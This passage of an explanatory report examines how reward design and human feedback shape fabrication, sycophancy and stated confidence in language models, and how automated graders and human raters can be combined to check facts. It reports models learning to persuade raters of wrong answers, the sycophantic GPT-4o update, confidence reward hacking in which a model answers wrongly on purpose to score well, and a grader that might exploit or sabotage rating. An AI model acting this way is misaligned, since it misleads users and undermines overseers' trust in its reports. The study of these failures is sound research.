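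The missing text explains much of that difference, but perhaps not all of it. Chandna and colleagues also tested the new model and prompts with the stories cut again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the model needed the full story to learn the task. But the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The change of model or prompting must therefore have contributed to the difference, although elsewhere they attribute the pattern entirely to the missing text.

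Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information deliberately. They argued that a hurried person can't check a long article either, and that judges in earlier experiments had not seen the whole story. They also argued that training software often truncates text and that many companies can't afford to train on long inputs. Chandna and colleagues answered that the judges in the earlier experiments had other aids, and that the 2024 paper mentions neither the truncation nor the missing story.

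The reply is more convincing as a reason for hiding the story from the reward model than from the model that wrote the answers. Developers often have to rely on raters who can't check everything, and a reward model without the story is an extreme version of that. But hiding the story from the answering model leaves persuasion as almost the only way to earn a higher reward, and a developer who found this fault would fix it.

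Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so its measurements still stand. People accepted more wrong answers from these models after training, which shows that a model can learn to persuade people through a reward that never directly involved them. But the reading experiment no longer shows that ordinary, well-built RLHF has this effect, or how large the effect would be.

The programming result is less seriously undermined, but it is also uncertain. The experiment's code truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the programming experiment or the one with the task-specific reward model. They accept the general claim that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and consider it better established for feedback from users than from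 paid raters.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, a problem with user feedback led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, after a few days. The update had made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with users too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

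OpenAI trains its models on several rewards, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The GPT‑4o update added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. An earlier OpenAI statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gave the simpler explanation that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

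The checks before release also relied partly on user approval. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the formal tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update based on the users' response, finished the rollout on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April.

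This evidence comes from a real product, and OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate its own mistake. But the evidence doesn't isolate the effect of the feedback buttons, because OpenAI changed several things together and called its explanation an early assessment. The case shows that a model can learn to please users in ways that harm them. OpenAI gives no figures for factual errors, so it is unknown whether the model also invented more facts.

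The episode changed how OpenAI treats fabrication. Until then, it had mostly used its tests for hallucination and deception to track progress, and poor results did not directly block a release. It has since committed to treating hallucination and deception as reasons to delay a release, even when user tests look good.

### Early attempts to reward accuracy

In 2021, OpenAI tried to help raters check facts. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues trained versions of GPT-3 to search the web and quote passages in support of their answers. Raters compared pairs of answers alongside these passages, so they could check whether the sources supported the claims without doing their own research. They made about 21,500 comparisons, most of which were used to train a reward model. The best system wrote 64 answers to each question and used the reward model to choose one.

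People preferred WebGPT's answers to those of human researchers who had used the same browser 56% of the time. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, 75% of its answers were true and 54% were both true and informative. GPT-3 scored lower on both measures, but the comparison doesn't separate the effects of web access, human examples and the reward model. Nakano and colleagues did not directly measure how often WebGPT invented plausible details, because raters struggled to spot subtle cases.

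Nakano and colleagues also saw that their method rewarded models for choosing sources that raters would find convincing, even if those sources gave an unbalanced picture. In one answer, the system quoted an unreliable source to support the claim that thinking about a wish can make it come true. Its citations could also make such mistakes look more authoritative to users. The researchers suggested training models to find evidence both for and against a claim.

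The following year, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described InstructGPT, the model that established the standard RLHF recipe. They measured invention on tasks such as summarising, where the output should contain nothing that is missing from the supplied text. InstructGPT added such information in 21% of cases and GPT-3 in 41%. (This 21% is unrelated to the error recall in the deterrence calculation.)

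The result is evidence against the idea that training on human preferences always increases fabrication. But raters had the source in front of them in these tasks, so inventions were relatively easy to catch. The comparison also doesn't show how much the preference data contributed, because InstructGPT had also learned from answers written by people. And it measures faithfulness to the source, not factuality.

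InstructGPT also hedged too much on easy questions. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it learned to hedge partly because they had told raters to reward humility about what the model knows.

InstructGPT could hedge and still fabricate support for a claim. When a user asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, its answer included both a caveat that there was no hard scientific evidence and a claim that "some experts believe" a sock helps the brain return from its meditative state. A rater who rewarded the cautious tone could also have rewarded the fabricated claim about experts.

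### Reward models and expressions of doubt

Without such instructions, reward models often favour confident wording. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added a high confidence score (7 to 10) to one copy of a response and a low score (0 to 3) to another. The reward models consistently preferred the copy with the high score, even for responses that people had originally rejected. Since the copies were otherwise identical, the stated confidence must have caused the difference.

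This bias could carry over into the models they train. Leng and colleagues compared two models, each before and after preference training. When rating their confidence from 0 to 10, the earlier versions gave a wider spread of scores, while the later versions mostly gave scores near the top, whether their answers were right or wrong.

Leng and colleagues tried two corrections. In one, they trained the reward model further on preferred and rejected responses with added confidence scores. It learned to favour high confidence for the preferred response and low confidence for the rejected one. In the other, they left the reward model alone and adjusted its score during training:

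r = r̂ + 2(r̂ − m)(s − 0.5)

Here r̂ is the reward for the answer without its stated confidence, m is a running average of recent rewards, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If the average is 1.0 and a weak answer gets 0.4, stating 90% confidence gives an adjusted reward of 0.4 + 2 × (−0.6) × 0.4, or −0.08. Stating 20% gives 0.76. When an answer's reward is above average, higher stated confidence raises the adjusted reward.

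Both methods brought stated confidence closer to accuracy. On a set of school mathematics problems, the corrected reward model reduced the average gap between the two, called expected calibration error, by 6.44 percentage points compared with an uncorrected one, and raised accuracy by 2.73 points. Lowering confidence on every answer can also reduce the gap, without helping to separate right answers from wrong ones. On some of the other datasets, the corrected models were slightly worse at separating them.

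Both methods treat a preferred or high-scoring answer as one that deserves confidence, so a convincing answer with an invented source could earn an extra reward for sounding certain. These corrections are easy to apply because they use no new information about truth, but they depend on the same raters who may have missed the invented source.

Newer reward models are still biased against hedged answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, including the top scorer on a standard benchmark. They began some answers with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" and left others plain. When both versions were wrong, all five models scored the plain one higher. When only the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy at choosing it over a plain wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6%.

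This bias looks stronger than the slight penalty for hedging that Fradkin and colleagues found in users' votes. The tests are too different for a direct comparison, but reward models may amplify a mild human preference.

Fein and colleagues reduced the bias without retraining the reward models. A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers and computes a score from that list. The researchers averaged the lists for hedged answers and for plain ones, and took the difference between the two averages as the direction that represents hedging. They then removed the component along that direction from every answer's list. For example, if a list had only two numbers, 3 and 4, and hedging affected only the first, the corrected list would be 0 and 4, and the score could no longer depend on the hedge.

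After the correction, all five models preferred plain wording on questions where they could identify the right answer and hedged wording where they could not. Their general accuracy on a separate benchmark did not fall significantly. The same method worked poorly for sycophancy, which does not seem to correspond to a single direction.

Correcting one bias can also create another. Developers of several newer reward models had tried to remove the preference for long answers. Fein and colleagues found that these models penalised length instead, and sometimes chose a short wrong answer over a long correct one.

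### Rewarding individual claims

To reward truth more directly, developers need to know which claims are false. Suppose an answer about penicillin has two true sentences and one that cites the invented Dr Tennick. A low reward for the whole answer discourages all three sentences, and training can separate the invention from the rest only after many similar answers. If a rater marks the exact span of words that is false, the developer can penalise that span and reward the other words.

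Such marks show the model where an error is, but they don't help with errors the rater misses. They can make the problem worse if training treats every unmarked claim as true. Cecil and Freedman's raters worked section by section, and a developer who rewarded every section they left unmarked would have reinforced most of the mistakes. Wen and colleagues asked raters only whether whole outputs were correct, and they suggest testing whether more detailed human feedback is harder to exploit.

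An automated version replaces the rater's marks with a factuality check on each sentence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe one such method in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. The model adds a confidence score c to every sentence it writes. The reward is ln(c) if the sentence is true and ln(1 − c) if it is false, which heavily penalizes false sentences given high confidence. At 90% confidence, a true sentence scores −0.11 and a false one −2.30.

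But a false sentence with 1% confidence scores −0.01, which is better than the true sentence at 90%. The reward trains the model to report its confidence accurately, but not to prefer true sentences. A model could fill an answer with invented claims, label each one as almost certainly false, and get a nearly perfect score.

### Rewarding honesty without rewarding wrong answers

Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking, and work out which rewards prevent it. They consider a model that gives an answer with confidence c and receives one reward if the answer is right and another if it is wrong. A good scheme should give the highest expected reward when the model reports its confidence honestly, and that expected reward should rise with the probability that the answer is right.

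The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, gives −(1 − c)² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one. Honest confidence gets the best average score, but a model that deliberately answers wrongly and states a confidence near zero gets almost 0, the maximum. Damani and colleagues, whose work Tan and colleagues extend, fixed this by adding 1 point for a correct answer. If p is the chance that the answer is right, the expected reward is then

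p(1 − (1 − c)²) − (1 − p)c² = 2pc − c²

The expected reward is highest when c = p, where it equals p². The model therefore does best by reporting its true confidence, and the reward grows as its answers become more reliable.

The balance between the two parts matters. Suppose a model can give either its best guess, which has a 60% chance of being right, or an answer it knows is wrong.

| Reward | Best guess, with 60% confidence | Deliberately wrong, with almost 0% confidence |
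|---|---|---|
| Brier score only | −0.24 | About 0 |
| 1 point for correctness plus the Brier score | 0.36 | About 0 |
| 1 point for correctness plus three times the Brier score | −0.12 | About 0 |

With the triple weight, the model gains by answering wrongly whenever its best guess has less than a two-thirds chance of being right. It would still try to answer easier questions correctly, so a developer who looked only at those might not notice the failure. Tan and colleagues show that this selective failure can arise when models are trained on realistic datasets, while schemes that meet their conditions resist it. If an evaluator counts "I don't know" as wrong, the same flaw can encourage a model to decline questions it could probably answer.

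Kalai and colleagues' penalty for wrong answers leads to the same solution. Their rule uses one confidence threshold t at a time, but Tan and colleagues prove that combining many thresholds produces a sound reward. With a weight of 2(1 − t) on each threshold up to the stated confidence, the total for a right answer is

∫₀ᶜ 2(1 − t) dt = 1 − (1 − c)²

and the total for a wrong answer is

−∫₀ᶜ 2(1 − t) × t/(1 − t) dt = −c²

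Damani and colleagues proposed these rewards. Other weights also give sound schemes, some of which penalize overconfidence more heavily. In one, a right answer earns c and a wrong one earns c + ln(1 − c). A model with a 50% chance of being right would score about 0.055 points lower on average by claiming 70% confidence than by claiming 50%, but only 0.032 lower by claiming 30%. Tan and colleagues found that models trained with such rewards tended to be less confident, which could suit uses where a confident error does more harm than unnecessary doubt.

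Even a well-designed reward may have little effect on a model that almost always states the same high confidence. Reinforcement learning can only reward outputs that the model produces, so if the model never outputs "40%", training can't reinforce that answer in the cases where it would score higher. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) proposes an extra training stage, CalibSFT, before reinforcement learning. The model answers the same questions several times, and its results set the confidence it is trained to state. This stage does not train the model to imitate the reasoning behind its wrong answers.

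CalibSFT improved calibration across 16 benchmarks and several kinds of reinforcement learning, and made stated confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones. These academic benchmarks include the correct answers needed to calculate the rewards. For a long answer about a patient's symptoms or a point of law, a rater or an automated grader must find the false claims, and any they miss will count as correct.

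## Experiments with AI help for raters

People and automated graders make different mistakes, so an organisation that uses both may judge more claims correctly than one that uses either alone. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports tests at Google DeepMind of two ways to combine them. The first used the grader's verdict when its confidence was high and sent the remaining cases to people. The second gave raters parts of the grader's research to use in their own checks.

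### Sending uncertain cases to people

The test set was 1,918 sentences from answers Gemini gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three people trained in fact-checking had labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and their majority label served as the reference.

The grader was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained on human-written fact-checks. It split a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations as evidence, and explained whether each claim was accurate. It then gave a verdict on the whole sentence, which counted as inaccurate if any claim was false.

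The raters in the first round were 475 crowdworkers who did their own online research. Individually, they matched the reference label 75.1% of the time, and the majority vote of the five or so people who rated each sentence matched it 80.6% of the time. The grader scored 87.7%. (An appendix gives 84.7% for the majority vote, which is still below the grader.)

To measure the grader's confidence, the researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence and discarded any output that broke the required format, which left about 33 runs on average. The verdict that most of these runs reached became the grader's rating, and its confidence was the share of runs that reached it:

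confidence = (valid runs with the majority verdict)/(all valid runs)

If 20 of 33 runs return "accurate" and 13 return "inaccurate", the rating is "accurate" and the confidence is 20/33, or 0.61. With only two possible verdicts, confidence can't fall below 0.5.

The researchers kept the grader's rating when its confidence was above 0.62 and used the raters' majority vote otherwise. The narrowest split at which they kept the grader's rating was therefore 21 to 12 (0.64). This rule sent 280 sentences to the raters. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

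| Grader's confidence | Sentences | Grader right | Raters right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.62 | 1,638 | About 1,513 (92%) | Not used |
| 0.62 or below | 280 | About 169 (60.5%) | About 200 (71.3%) |

The combined system gets 1,713 of 1,918 sentences right (1,513 + 200), or 89.3%. This is 1.6 percentage points, or about 30 sentences, better than the grader alone. The difference is statistically significant, but the researchers chose the threshold using the same sentences they tested it on, so the gain might be smaller on new sentences.

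The table also shows that about 125 of the grader's roughly 236 errors were above the threshold, where no rater would see them. Even if raters had judged all 280 uncertain sentences perfectly, the combined accuracy would have reached only 93.5%. Confidence measures how consistently the grader's runs agree, so a misleading web page that causes the same error in every run produces a confidence of 1. A higher threshold would send raters more of the grader's errors, but also many sentences that the grader gets right and they get wrong. Combining the grader with raters was more accurate than the grader alone only at thresholds below about 0.74.

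### What to show a rater

In the second round, Jain and colleagues tested whether the grader's output could help people with the uncertain sentences. It might not have helped, since the grader was less accurate than the raters on those sentences. But the grader might have found a useful page even when its conclusion was wrong.

The experiment split a pool of crowdworkers into ten groups, with about 72 active raters in each. One group had no help. Eight saw different selections from the grader's output, which could include its search results, quotations chosen as evidence, explanations, verdicts and confidence. The tenth saw a "debate" made up of one output with arguments that the sentence was accurate and another with arguments that it was not. All nine groups with help also saw warnings that the material could be misleading.

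Only the combination of search results and evidence significantly improved overall accuracy. The table shows why the fuller display did not.

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the grader was right | Accuracy when the grader was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus explanations and verdicts | 86% | About 45% | 69.8% |

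The 45% is calculated from the other two figures in its row. When the grader was wrong, people who saw its explanations and verdicts did worse than if they had tossed a coin. This is over-reliance, which in this study means that help makes raters less accurate on the cases the grader gets wrong.

Raters over-relied on the grader whenever the display combined its overall verdict with explanations, a confidence score or both. The confidence score did not prevent this, even though it was low for every one of these sentences. When the grader was wrong, raters were also less accurate with the verdict alone, but that drop was small enough to be chance, so the experiment doesn't establish whether showing only the verdict does harm.

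Whether a display helps overall depends on how often the grader is right. If it is right on a share p of the sentences, and the display adds g percentage points to raters' accuracy on those and takes away l points on the others, the overall change is

p × g − (1 − p) × l

For the full display without confidence scores, g is 14.7 and l is about 16.5. On the uncertain sentences, where p is 0.605, the change is 8.9 − 6.5 = 2.4 points, which was not statistically significant. If p were 0.92, as it was above the threshold, the same effects would add about 12 points. But there is little reason to ask people about sentences above the threshold, because the grader's verdict is usually more accurate than theirs. Routing therefore leaves raters with the sentences on which it is risky to follow the grader.

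The advantage for evidence is less certain than it looks in the table. The difference from the unassisted group had a p-value of 0.023, but the study compared nine kinds of help with that group. If none of them worked and the comparisons were independent, there would still be about a 19% chance of at least one p-value this low. Raters also took longer when given evidence, perhaps because they opened the linked pages, so some of the benefit may come from the extra time.

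The researchers also offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay for reaching 80% accuracy, but these raters still relied too much on explanations and verdicts. With the bonus, evidence raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 72.4%, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

### Convincing explanations and invented bugs

In an earlier study, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness – Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong* (2023), Si, Goyal and colleagues had 80 crowdworkers check claims with either a language model's explanations or passages from a search system. The two groups were about equally accurate. The group with explanations worked faster but tended to follow them even when they were wrong. Showing people both why a claim might be true and why it might be false reduced this over-reliance, but did not produce significantly better results than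 the passages.

The DeepMind debate had a similar outcome. It caused no detectable over-reliance, but raters who saw it were right 64.9% of the time, slightly less often than raters without help. Jain and colleagues point out that they had not trained the grader to argue both sides, and that the debate display contained at least twice as much text as any other. Raters may have ignored it, so the result is weak evidence against debate in general.

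OpenAI's CriticGPT, described by McAleese and colleagues in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), was an early attempt to help raters judge code. The model wrote critiques that caught more bugs than paid reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. Reviewers who worked with it caught about as many bugs as the model alone (similar error recall) and made fewer false reports (higher error precision). Whether the team was better than CriticGPT alone therefore depends on how much false reports matter. Jain and colleagues describe the result less favourably, saying that the team could not exceed the AI's own performance.

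A 2024 review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that teams of people and AI often do worse than the better of the two alone, and that people are more likely to help in cases where they outperform the AI. Routing by confidence is one way to find those cases.

Later work also supports showing people the evidence. *Show me the evidence* (2026) compared explanations of an AI fact-checker's verdict with explanations of its uncertainty, and had a control group that saw only a numerical certainty. Participants found the explanations helpful, particularly when the AI was right or highly confident. In a similar experiment, described in a chapter of *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the underlying evidence was participants' most important consideration whether or not they also had explanations. People engaged with sources much more when the evidence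 appeared beside the answer than they usually do when an answer only links to it. These findings concern what people used and valued, which is a weaker test than accuracy because a rater can find a wrong explanation helpful.

### What changed with practice

The second round had too few ratings per sentence for a useful majority vote, so Jain and colleagues reran the evidence condition and opened it to everyone who had taken part before. In the rerun, the majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 uncertain sentences, or about 237. Adding the 1,513 sentences above the threshold that the grader got right gives an overall accuracy of roughly 91.2%, which matches the published 91.3% within rounding.

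The researchers compare this with the 89.3% from the first round and conclude that evidence improved the combined system. But the first-round raters had no help and less practice, so the two-point difference mixes the effect of evidence with the effect of practice.

A third round, with raters from the same pool, allows a fairer comparison. Without help, individual accuracy on the full set rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. Some of this gain may reflect stronger raters choosing to come back, as well as learning.

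| Raters whose majority vote decided the uncertain cases | Combined accuracy |
|---|---|
| First round, no help | 89.3% |
| Repeat of the evidence condition, open to earlier participants | 91.3% |
| Third round, no help | 90.3% |
| Third round, search results and evidence | 90.5% |
| Third round, full display with confidence | 88.9% |

Among practised raters, evidence added 0.2 points, an effect indistinguishable from zero. The 91.3% figure is higher than both third-round figures, perhaps partly because it drew on more ratings per sentence.

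With practised raters, the full display became harmful on the uncertain sentences. They were individually right 74.1% of the time without help and 70.0% of the time when they saw everything, including the confidence score. This would make sense if skill changes both terms in the formula, since someone who can already check a sentence well has less to gain from a correct verdict and more to lose by deferring to a wrong one.

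The benefit of routing held up better than the benefit of evidence. Combining unassisted people with the grader beat the grader's 87.7% in both the first and third rounds. However, a rating tool tested on newcomers may turn out to be useless or harmful a few months later.

### Crowdworkers, single sentences and human labels

The raters were general crowdworkers, not selected for fact-checking skill. A doctor or lawyer might use the same evidence differently and be better than the grader on different sentences.

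They also judged one sentence at a time, which Jain and colleagues chose because it made reliable reference labels easier to collect. Judgments of single sentences can't show whether raters would notice a misleading combination of true sentences, or a missing question like the one about the swallowed penny in the physicians' audit. Jain and colleagues also didn't ask whether the wording was overconfident, and they counted "can't confidently assess" as a wrong answer.

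Overall accuracy can also hide poor error recall, so the reported gains don't show how many additional falsehoods the raters found.

The accuracy of the reference labels matters most on the 280 uncertain sentences, because the whole gain from routing is about 30 sentences. If the trained labellers were wrong about 10% of the 280, 28 labels would be wrong, almost as many as the gain. Such errors could favour the raters. If a popular but false belief misled both the crowdworkers and the labellers, while the grader found a source that corrected it, the crowdworkers would count as right and the grader as wrong. The researchers reviewed some of the labels and found them very accurate, so 10% may be much too high. They expect reliable labels to become harder to get as models improve.

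Gemini 1.5 Pro is an old model. People would probably outperform a stronger grader on fewer sentences, and those sentences might be of a different kind. The method can be tried on a new grader, but there is no reason to expect 0.62 to be the right threshold for it.

### Graders in place of raters

Developers have gone beyond helping raters and used automated graders to produce the factuality figures they publish. The 75% agreement between people and OpenAI's GPT-5 grader covers only claims that the grader had extracted, so it doesn't account for false claims that the grader did not extract.

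The same system card describes a second grader, built from OpenAI's o3 model, for questions that call for long factual answers. It works in two steps:

1. One run of o3 lists all the factual claims in an answer that are relevant to the question.
2. Other runs receive the claims in batches of ten, along with the question and the full answer. They look up each claim on the web and mark it true, false or unsure.

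By this measure, the largest GPT-5 reasoning model made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3. However, o3 graded its own answers as well as GPT-5's, so it may have missed some of its own mistakes, in which case the true improvement would be larger. Web access should reduce this problem but may not remove it. The 75% agreement figure is for the first grader, so it isn't evidence that this one is reliable.

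OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a different test, which uses real ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had reported a factual error. The test measures whether the new model makes any error in its answer and whether it repeats the reported one. Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and its October *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, also have sections on this kind of test.

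These conversations reintroduce human judgement, but only for errors that users noticed. A user who believes an invented citation doesn't report it. The measure of any error can catch such inventions when they occur in the chosen conversations, but the test leaves out conversations in which nobody suspected an error. OpenAI warns that the error rates will be much higher than in ordinary use because the examples are especially prone to hallucination.

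The selection can also bias a comparison between models. If some of the reported errors came from GPT-5.6 Sol, the test would include questions Sol was already known to have failed. A new model that was no more accurate overall would fail on partly different questions, so it would look better on these.

In its account of the test, OpenAI doesn't say who or what finds the errors, or how well those judgements match people's. The results are therefore harder to assess than the GPT-5 figures, which at least came with a comparison with human raters.

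The lack of detail mattered when Astra came out. Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune, in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, that the launch post first listed the model's hallucination rate as 4.2%, then 2%, then 4.2% again. The figure for Sol went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. Astra's rate was 66% lower than Sol's on the first pair of numbers and 79% lower on the second. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the model version, the tools around it and the run, and that its corrections were meant to give the best estimate.

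Random variation could explain a change of that size in a small test. The difference between 4.2% and 2% in two independent runs would be little more than one standard error with 200 test items, and more than six with 5,000. But Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that the system card gave "barely any details" about OpenAI's internal hallucination test, not even the number of items.

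Anthropic has used people earlier in the process, to write the questions. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test of difficult factual questions that models answer without web search. Mythos Preview answered 60.1% correctly and was unsure about 12.9%, which leaves 27% wrong. The main score is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, or 33.1 points. This penalty of one point per wrong answer corresponds to a required confidence of 50% in the scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues. Such a test is easier to grade than an open conversation, but it covers only questions whose answers somebody already knows.

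### When a grader and a rater disagree

Agreement of 75% sounds poor, but it doesn't show which side is at fault. Suppose every claim is either true or false, and both the rater and the grader must decide. Whenever they disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. If the rater is wrong on a share e_r of the claims, the grader on a share e_g, and both on a share b, then

disagreement = e_r + e_g − 2b

If the rater and the grader disagree on 25% of the claims and share no errors, their error rates add up to 25%. The rater could be 95% accurate and the grader 80%, or the other way round. If they also share errors on 5% of the claims, their error rates add up to 35%, so the rater could be 75% accurate and the grader 90%. Those figures are close to the ones in the DeepMind study, so a grader can agree with raters 75% of the time and be considerably more accurate than they are.

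Estimating how accurate the grader and the raters are requires adjudication. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 claims, the two sides disagree on 250, and adjudicators side with the grader on 175 and with the raters on 75. If there were no shared errors, the grader would be 92.5% accurate and the raters 82.5%. If the adjudicators also check 100 of the 750 claims on which the two sides agreed and find 4 wrong verdicts, that suggests about 30 shared errors in all, which lowers the estimates to 89.5% and 79.5%.

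The grader did better than people in the disagreements that OpenAI inspected, which is good evidence that it catches things people miss, as the grader in the medical study also did. But inspecting disagreements doesn't show how many false claims both the grader and the people accepted, and those claims would make a published hallucination rate too low.

The adjudicators' independence also matters. An adjudicator who reads the grader's reasoning before deciding is in a similar position to the DeepMind raters who saw explanations and verdicts, and may be persuaded to accept a wrong answer. It would be safer to show adjudicators each side's evidence without its conclusion, and to hide which side is the machine.

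Even when the same grader checks two models, its errors distort the comparison unless it misses the same proportion of each model's false claims. Suppose 10% of an old model's claims and 8% of a new one's are false, and the grader misses 20% of the old model's false claims but 40% of the new one's, because they are more plausible. Ignoring false alarms, the measured rates would be 8% and 4.8%, so the developer would report a 40% reduction in the rate of false claims when the real reduction was 20%.

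### Where people are still needed

People still have to supply the answers used to check a grader. Three trained people labelled every sentence in the DeepMind study, and Arena's search agents need verified annotations to be calibrated. This labelling is slow and takes more expertise than ordinary rating because the remaining cases are the difficult ones.

Human raters decide what counts as an error. Valjakka and colleagues found that capable graders applied the same written definition very differently, so someone has to inspect what a grader flags before trusting its totals. Raters who can only choose "true", "false" or "unsure" can't record that the word "certainly" was unjustified. Checking some claims, such as a nurse's qualification, may require records that aren't on the web.

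Jain and colleagues add reasons to keep human raters even if automated graders become more accurate than people. A model trained against an automated grader may learn to exploit the grader's weaknesses, and people with different weaknesses could notice. A sufficiently capable grader might also sabotage the rating process, so they argue that developers shouldn't fully trust its output without better ways to supervise it.

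For both reasons, people should check some of the cases the grader is sure about, which a confidence-based routing rule never sends them. In the DeepMind data, about 7.6% of the confident verdicts were wrong, so a random sample of 100 would contain around eight errors. Raters who caught only a fifth of them, as the first readers of the medical answers did, would find one or two and might conclude that the grader was nearly perfect. Having skilled people check a small sample thoroughly, with time to open the sources, would therefore be more useful than having them skim a large one.
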